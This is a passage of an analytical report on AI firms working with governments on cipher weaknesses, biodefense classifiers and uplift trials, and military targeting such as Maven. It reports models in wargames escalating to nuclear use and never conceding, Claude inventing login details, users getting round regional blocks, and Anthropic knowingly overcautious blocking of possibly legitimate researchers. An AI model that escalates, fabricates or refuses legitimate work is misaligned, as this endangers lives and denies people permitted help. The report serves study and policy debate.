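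Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at any significant finding. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was protecting the companies from foreign spies. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA probably did ask for one, since several news organisations reported the request and the agency's reply did not address it directly.

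### The case for months of secrecy

A published method would help attackers immediately and defenders only slowly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem early, do not expect to finish moving their own systems to a new cipher until the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small banks will presumably take longer. Switching will not protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it later.

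A pause goes further than withholding publication because it keeps the company from creating something worth stealing. Sabin and Olson note that a working algorithm would be a prime target for foreign spies even if its discoverers behaved responsibly. Altman, whose company had to stop its own work, said on a podcast that encryption is "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

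Secrecy of this kind has worked before. In 1974 IBM researchers designing DES, a cipher the US government later adopted, discovered a powerful general way of attacking ciphers. After talks with the NSA, they strengthened DES against it and kept the technique to themselves. Academic cryptographers published it only around 1990. But very few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas any laboratory with a strong enough model can now look for weaknesses.

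### The case against it

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Google managed to keep its improved quantum attack on elliptic curves secret for only about two months.

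If the illustrative 80% rate applied to ciphers, a weakness found in July would have had only about an even chance of staying secret until December. The true rate could be lower, because this work needs rare skills and a lot of computing power. Still, two companies separately found weaknesses within months.

Stopping research also leaves defenders knowing less. People trust a cipher when it has survived attempts to break it, and defenders now need to know how far the weaknesses extend and which systems to replace first. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. The replacements need testing too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers at first thought it impractical, and the companies say it is unrelated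 to the secret findings, but it would be risky to stop examining ciphers that are about to come into wide use. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and independent experts argue that controls on research would harm national security.

The conflict between the NSA's two jobs, protecting communications and intercepting them, applies to ciphers too. If the agency is told first, a company can't tell whether it wants time to protect people or to read their messages. China has had a comparable rule for software since 2021. Makers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers have found evidence that the reports reach Chinese intelligence. American officials would find it hard to object to that rule if they were creating a similar one for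 ciphers.

The NSA's conduct in December counts in its favour. It told everyone to abandon the weak ciphers, which made the weaknesses less useful for future spying, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than even the companies expected. CAISI, which has no spying mission, also heard about the problem. But the weaknesses could still help the NSA read old recordings, and cryptographers have good reason after Dual_EC to want more than the NSA's assurances.

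Separating the method from the warning makes much of this disagreement easier to resolve. There is a strong case for keeping a method secret until important systems have moved, but keeping the warning secret is much harder to justify, because people go on sending messages that adversaries can record and buying equipment they may have to replace. The NSA itself says that some devices have ciphers built into their hardware that owners may never be able to update. The companies won't give exact dates, so nobody outside can judge how much of the delay since the summer was necessary.

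A warning without details can also cause harm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curve cryptography, fell below $52,000 amid rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. Companies could reduce the guesswork by naming the affected ciphers, and perhaps by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did in March.

An AI company that finds an ordinary software flaw should first tell whoever can repair it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. A cipher has no owner who can repair it, so it is reasonable for the company to tell the government, which has the expertise and can coordinate a response. The company could send the same report to NIST and CISA on the day it tells the NSA, and agree a date by which the public will be warned. Officials could ask for an extension, but they would have to persuade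 NIST and CISA, whose job is to protect the people using the cipher.

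## What cooperation on biodefense involves and what it risks

AI companies depend on governments more in biology than in cyber security. A company can check how dangerous a software flaw is by writing an exploit and running it. Checking a model's dangerous answer about a virus is much harder because it takes a secure laboratory, trained staff and sometimes the virus itself, all of which governments have.

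### What each side brings

Governments also know which weapons hostile states and terrorist groups have tried to build, and they keep much of this secret. They can pass laws, such as one requiring DNA manufacturers to check their orders, and they decide which vaccines doctors may use. Companies control the models and the safeguards around them, and they can see what their customers ask.

Customers' questions can reveal a weapons project early. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible biological misuse. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users had got round the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the research may have been gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse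 of AI* (2026) says none of these users had access to its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic stopped possible biological weapons work but could not tell whether it was legitimate (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Vaccine research can look much like weapons research, and the company told reporters it had chosen to be overcautious (Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*). A government might be able to tell the difference, since it may know who the scientists are and who pays them. But a company that reports people on such uncertain evidence will probably report some innocent researchers.

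### How a nuclear agency shared what it knew

The best-documented way of sharing secret knowledge comes from nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that spots dangerous conversations. It went roughly like this:

1. In April 2024 NNSA experts began trying to get weapons information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)).
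2. After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
4. The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic would not show the NNSA its users' conversations. So Anthropic invented more than 300 test prompts (FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the classifier's answers, and Anthropic improved it.

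Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Nearly three quarters of the prompts must therefore have been dangerous, so if there were about 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have almost an even chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

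The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged people discussing news from the Middle East, but a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is good evidence that it works outside the original test, though Anthropic has not reported catching a real weapon maker.

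The same method could work for biology, because the agency shares warning signs without revealing the underlying secrets. But biology is harder to filter, because thousands of scientists study dangerous viruses to treat or prevent disease, while very few people outside weapons laboratories need to know how to build a nuclear bomb. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's safeguards on Fable already pass a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to a weaker model.

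### What government testers can find out

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute both work with OpenAI on biological risk. In 2025, the British institute tested OpenAI models with no guardrails, as well as prototypes of new safeguards. Testers need the unguarded models to find out what a model could teach an attacker, and the safeguards to find out whether an attacker could get that information.

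Los Alamos has also tested people in a laboratory. In a study with OpenAI, it asked non-experts to use AI to learn how to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, a harmless stand-in for more dangerous work. OpenAI supplied the models and Los Alamos designed the experiment. Its *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reports that AI can improve novices' skills at complex experiments, but the study was a small pilot and provides little evidence of how large the effect is.

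Outside testers are also useful because companies' own judgements can rest on very few people. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a new biological or chemical weapon. A review by MCNAIR found that this conclusion relied heavily on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Governments could provide more experts, including some with security clearances.

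### How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without it. Most trials measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

The newest trial, from November 2026, instead compares two models. Reflection, one of the Pentagon's classified suppliers, tested whether its Beam model would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing rival, Kimi K3, would. This is a sensible test before a release, because a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

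Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 527 people with little training to plan imaginary attacks, and 139 of them planned biological ones. Some had only a search engine, and some had an unreleased frontier model, which the paper does not name. Others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

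The study counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. By this standard, the uplift was not material for biological plans. It was for radiological plans, so Amazon added safeguards, and the model passed a retest. The standard is strict, since it would not count uplift from a model that helped people only with new plans. Still, the biological result is fairly reassuring, because the experts gave even the AI-assisted plans a very low chance of causing mass casualties.

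People with more training may gain more. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview included a virology trial. Biologists with doctorates who used the model averaged 4.3 critical errors in their written protocols, compared with 6.5 for users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Fewer errors on paper do not necessarily mean success in the lab, but a drop of more than half from the internet-only group is large enough to take seriously.

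The best evidence about actual laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either only the internet or both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each novice worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

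The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5, all with their safety classifiers off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks of the study. In the AI group, 5.2% (4 of 77) finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

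The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing. A later analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group.

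METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that the result is surprising because o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or may miss a wrong answer. For example, models often gave the participants incorrect DNA sequences. Laboratory work also takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text.

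AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The same review cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known human virus, which is worrying even if most beginners would fail to follow the guidance.

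The Active Site laboratory trial tested models that are now well over a year old, so repeating it with newer models would be valuable. Forecasters thought that if a repeat found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double (Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). There also seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can let experts test far more designs than before. So governments should worry at least as much about trained people as about beginners.

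### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories usually order pieces of DNA from companies that make them. Many of these companies first compare each order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens, and look more closely at any match. Unlike a classifier on Claude or ChatGPT, this check also works against someone who has downloaded an AI model that has no safeguards.

But AI could weaken this check. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and design software can change the protein's sequence while trying to keep the shape. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft used open-source software to redesign proteins of concern. The team sent the new sequences to four developers of screening software, whose tools failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones (AIChE's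 *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025)).

Microsoft says the team spent ten months working quietly on patches before publishing. Three of the four developers deployed them. Even with the patches, the tools missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work (Particle News). Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been dangerous.

Microsoft also had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists need the data and software to check the study, but attackers could use them too. Microsoft gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of experts then decides whether to give them access. Microsoft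 gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running, and the journal *Science* accepted the arrangement.

This seems better than complete secrecy. The public knows about the weakness, the people who can fix it have the details, and independent scientists can check the claims. Neither Microsoft nor an intelligence agency decides who gets access. The encryption findings of 2026 might benefit from a similar scheme, though replacing a cipher takes much longer than patching screening software.

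A patch helps only if DNA companies screen their orders. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls for stronger screening, and the company says screening is still largely voluntary and uneven (Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*). Governments, unlike AI companies, could make screening compulsory.

### Finding outbreaks early and making vaccines faster

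AI may also help catch outbreaks sooner. Scientists can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, most of which comes from harmless bacteria and viruses. Software then looks for unfamiliar sequences, or for a known pathogen that is becoming more common. A model could compare the results with hospital records and reports of sick animals, and alert public health staff, who would decide whether to investigate.

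A model can suggest many vaccine designs and predict which are worth testing in a laboratory. This could shorten the early research, but people would still have to run clinical trials and build production lines.

OpenAI has the most detailed company programme. It released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May, announced free access for selected groups that build biological defences, and access for some American and allied government teams. One partner, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is working on DNA screening. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory hopes to find better treatments, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to speed up vaccine development, including for Ebola.

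In October the British government announced a larger project, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent nonprofit that starts with early detection and medical research. The government is providing £100 million, OpenAI has promised another £100 million, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million. The companies' contributions are mostly free use of their models and computers, which probably costs them less than the headline figures and which the lab cannot use to pay for nurses, sampling equipment or factories.

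So far these programmes have mostly delivered access and partnerships. There is no public sign that they have caught an outbreak earlier or produced a vaccine. They are new, so this is not a failure, but their benefits are still largely unproven. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises to measure both how well the tools improve defences and how they could cause harm. Publishing simple measures would help, such as how many days sooner a system raised an alarm.

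People disagree about whether AI will help defenders or attackers more. The virus researcher Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, expects AI to bring cures before harms. He points out that the success rate of software for designing proteins that bind to a target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about one in two in 2025. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, think AI speeds up attack much more than defence, because defence depends on physical equipment.

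Both could be right, because scientists might design a vaccine in days and then wait months for trials and production while the disease spreads. That makes government capacity essential, and the Trump administration is now rebuilding biosecurity work after earlier cuts (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*). Kaelber also thinks safeguards on chatbots would do less to prevent biological attacks than to prevent cyber attacks, because the most important biological tools are specialised design programs. If so, a company could do more good by helping to improve DNA screening and vaccines than by refining its own filters.

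### When defence looks like weapons research

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Research on vaccines and detectors is therefore legal. But scientists sometimes study how a weapon might work to defend against it, and to an outsider this may look much like weapons development. The treaty has no inspectors who could check which it is.

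The Soviet Union exploited this weakness by joining the convention and then secretly running a huge weapons programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Secrecy had made it easy for each side to suspect the other.

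American defensive work has also caused alarm. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how it worked. The government said the project was defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke, or came close to breaking, the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had not declared the project to the treaty's other members.

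Cooperation with AI companies could create similar suspicions. One of OpenAI's partners, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, plans to use GPT-Rosalind partly for "emerging biothreat characterization", or finding out what a new threat can do. This may help scientists design a treatment, but foreign officials could reasonably ask how far the work goes. Anthropic could not tell from its users' conversations whether the five groups it blocked were working on weapons, and a foreign government that can't see inside an American laboratory has even less information to go on.

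OpenAI's biodefense plan bars approved users from designing, planning or carrying out dangerous gain-of-function research. This useful limit would be hard to enforce on a secret network, for the same reasons that apply to the Pentagon contracts. Compliance would be easier to check if companies gave priority to civilian institutions and published each project's purpose. Governments could also declare the projects through the convention's voluntary information exchange.

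Openness does not always prevent accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, even though the United States had publicly described its support for public health laboratories there. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no such weapons programme. But because the support was public, other countries had a way to judge the claim.

### The danger from trusted insiders

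In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, and that he had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains.

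If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in US biodefense. Company programmes that give trusted scientists stronger models mostly check a person's identity, employer and purpose, and Ivins would probably have passed all three checks.

The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to misuse a model in a given year. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one tries is about 1% a year, and with 20,000 it is about 18%. These figures are illustrative, and most attempts would probably fail because the user would also need materials, equipment and time. A company can also record what people do with a model and cut off their access, which it couldn't do if they had a flask of anthrax.

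Under its plan, OpenAI would monitor use and could narrow or withdraw access. Companies could also give each team only the abilities it needs, and require a second person to approve the most sensitive requests. For example, a group that tracks disease in sewage doesn't need help altering viruses. But when a government laboratory runs a model on its own secret network, the company may not see the records of its use, and the laboratory itself would have to catch insiders who misuse the model.

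### Why many opponents of military work accept biodefense

Most people who object to weapons and surveillance don't object to vaccines. A vaccine against a new virus can protect people in every country, including rival ones, and natural outbreaks would justify developing one even if nobody made a biological weapon. The CSET survey described earlier found much more willingness to help with disaster relief than with combat equipment, and biodefense is more like disaster relief.

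*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's protective uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes a security case for these uses, arguing that a country gives enemies less reason to attack if it can detect an attack, trace it and recover quickly. This kind of deterrence threatens nobody, but like other defences it could make a government bolder.

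Some opponents would still object to the partners, because Los Alamos and the NNSA both work on nuclear weapons. Someone who rejects all ties with the military, as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia urge, could not easily accept the nuclear classifier. But the classifier is meant to stop others from building a bomb, and it does nothing to improve American weapons. It should be acceptable to people who object to particular uses rather than to all contact with weapons laboratories.

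The evidence supports cooperation most clearly on DNA screening, where the patches measurably improved detection and the main details went through an independent body. It also supports testing models, since without trials people would have to guess whether AI that does well on exams is also dangerous in a laboratory. The case for cooperating on faster vaccines and earlier warnings is plausible but unproven. The case is weakest for secret research on what new pathogens could do, because neither the company nor the countries that may feel threatened can easily confirm that the work is defensive.

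## How AI models have performed in military use

Anthropic says today's models are too unreliable to control weapons. Zegart writes, in the collection by Langlotz and colleagues, that AI already outperforms people in some combat scenarios, but gives no examples. Both could be right, because much more depends on the model in some military uses than in others.

When a model does office work, such as drafting a memo, the user can usually see a mistake and fix it. When it summarises intelligence reports that an analyst may not have time to read, the analyst could easily miss an invented fact. When it helps with planning and target selection, it influences what a force attacks, though a person gives the order. In a fully autonomous weapon, nobody checks the choice of target before the weapon fires.

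Models are probably good enough for office work, since businesses use the same ones for the same chores and mistakes do little harm. But the Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil cover only the number of users, not errors or hours saved. The case for using models to summarise intelligence is more mixed. Claude sometimes invented login details when Chinese hackers used it in 2025, and an analyst would have to catch mistakes like that. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. There is no public record of the US military letting a frontier model choose and attack targets on its own, so most of the dispute is about planning and target selection.

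### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets Pentagon policy on weapons that work partly or wholly without an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an official 2018 paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", with no fixed level that applies to every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version.

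The Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy, according to Just Security. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, doesn't need an operator to select targets or supervise it.

The directive allows all three. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. If the weapon can't finish within those limits, it must stop or get the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The Pentagon also requires realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon.

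One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment rather than people. It would probably cover the automated laser in Michael's example of a night-time drone attack, if someone supervised it.

The directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover software that ranks targets for an officer. A language model could therefore help choose a thousand targets without the senior review that a new type of autonomous drone would need. The law of war still requires the officer to take feasible steps to verify each target.

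### What Maven did in Venezuela and Iran

The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports, and identifies possible targets. Users can then plan a strike in a single program by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also helps users choose weapons.

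Maven contains at least two kinds of AI. The military has used image-recognition software since 2017 to look for things such as vehicles in pictures and video. Language models, which were added much later, work mainly with text. How well one kind performs is weak evidence of how well the other does.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding. The Pentagon has not published which models Maven now uses for which tasks.

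The January raid in Venezuela that captured Maduro provides almost no evidence about how well AI models perform. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in the raid, through Palantir. Claude's role is not publicly known. It might have summarised intercepted messages or translated a document, and the raid might have succeeded without it.

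Much more is known about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes.

Accounts conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Futurism, citing the New York Times, describes Claude as helping to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a ranked list of points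 of interest could become a list of targets once an officer approved it.

The speed did not bring a quick victory, and almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The software may have worked well, but a government that can find targets quickly still doesn't know whether hitting them will win the war.

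### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren. By July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). US forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but did not adequately verify it. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence.

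The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but some preliminary findings have leaked. The New York Times, as cited by Futurism, reports that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information. Semafor reports that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

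EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but says the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved. The Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the inquiry, according to Amnesty International USA.

So far the evidence points to old data and poor checking more than to a faulty model, though the software may still have contributed. If Maven did recommend the school because of an old database entry, it repeated a human mistake and may have made it look more credible. But a system that compared new pictures with old ones, or found the analyst's note, might have prevented the strike.

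Amodei said that even if the military had used Claude in the strike, this would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude." He is right about what the red line covers, which means that Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons does not protect against this kind of mistake.

### What earlier versions of Maven did

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier case, relying partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, says that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

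If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it. Better image recognition would not have helped establish this, and could have made things worse by giving the commander more vehicles to judge during a raid.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose, but Maven may not have been the cause. Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret.

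The only public accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told the paper that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. These figures are a good reason for caution about image recognition in weapons, but they don't measure today's language models.

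### Whether people check a machine's advice

Requiring a person to approve each target helps only if that person sometimes rejects one. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily "automation bias".

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched instruments in a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report an important event. Both groups had instruments that showed everything they needed. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

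In a larger test, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers overconfident in AI. But the participants were members of the public whose mistakes harmed nobody, so trained officers might behave differently.

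During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes this and says that analysts examine each target independently. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that when people approve machine-made lists, the military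 has in effect "automated" targeting, even if the system is not strictly an autonomous weapon.

Langlotz raises a similar problem from his experience with medical AI, where it isn't always clear what keeping a human "in the loop" means. He asks whether a pilot is really in the loop after switching on an autopilot that makes split-second targeting decisions.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 and all now very old, run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

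Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do.
3. It chose a private action, which could differ from the signal, from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
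4. Both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident.

| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

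Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of simulated accidents, though it had already chosen very aggressive actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

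These results are a poor guide to how often a model would advise a real officer to use nuclear weapons. The models were playing leaders in a game with winners and losers, and nobody died if they chose badly. An officer would usually ask a narrower question and discuss the answer with colleagues. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario.

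That sensitivity is probably the most useful finding for real officers. If a deadline can make a cautious model aggressive, tests in calm conditions may not predict its advice in a crisis. A better experiment would give experienced officers the same planning problem with and without a model, and compare the plans they approved.

### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

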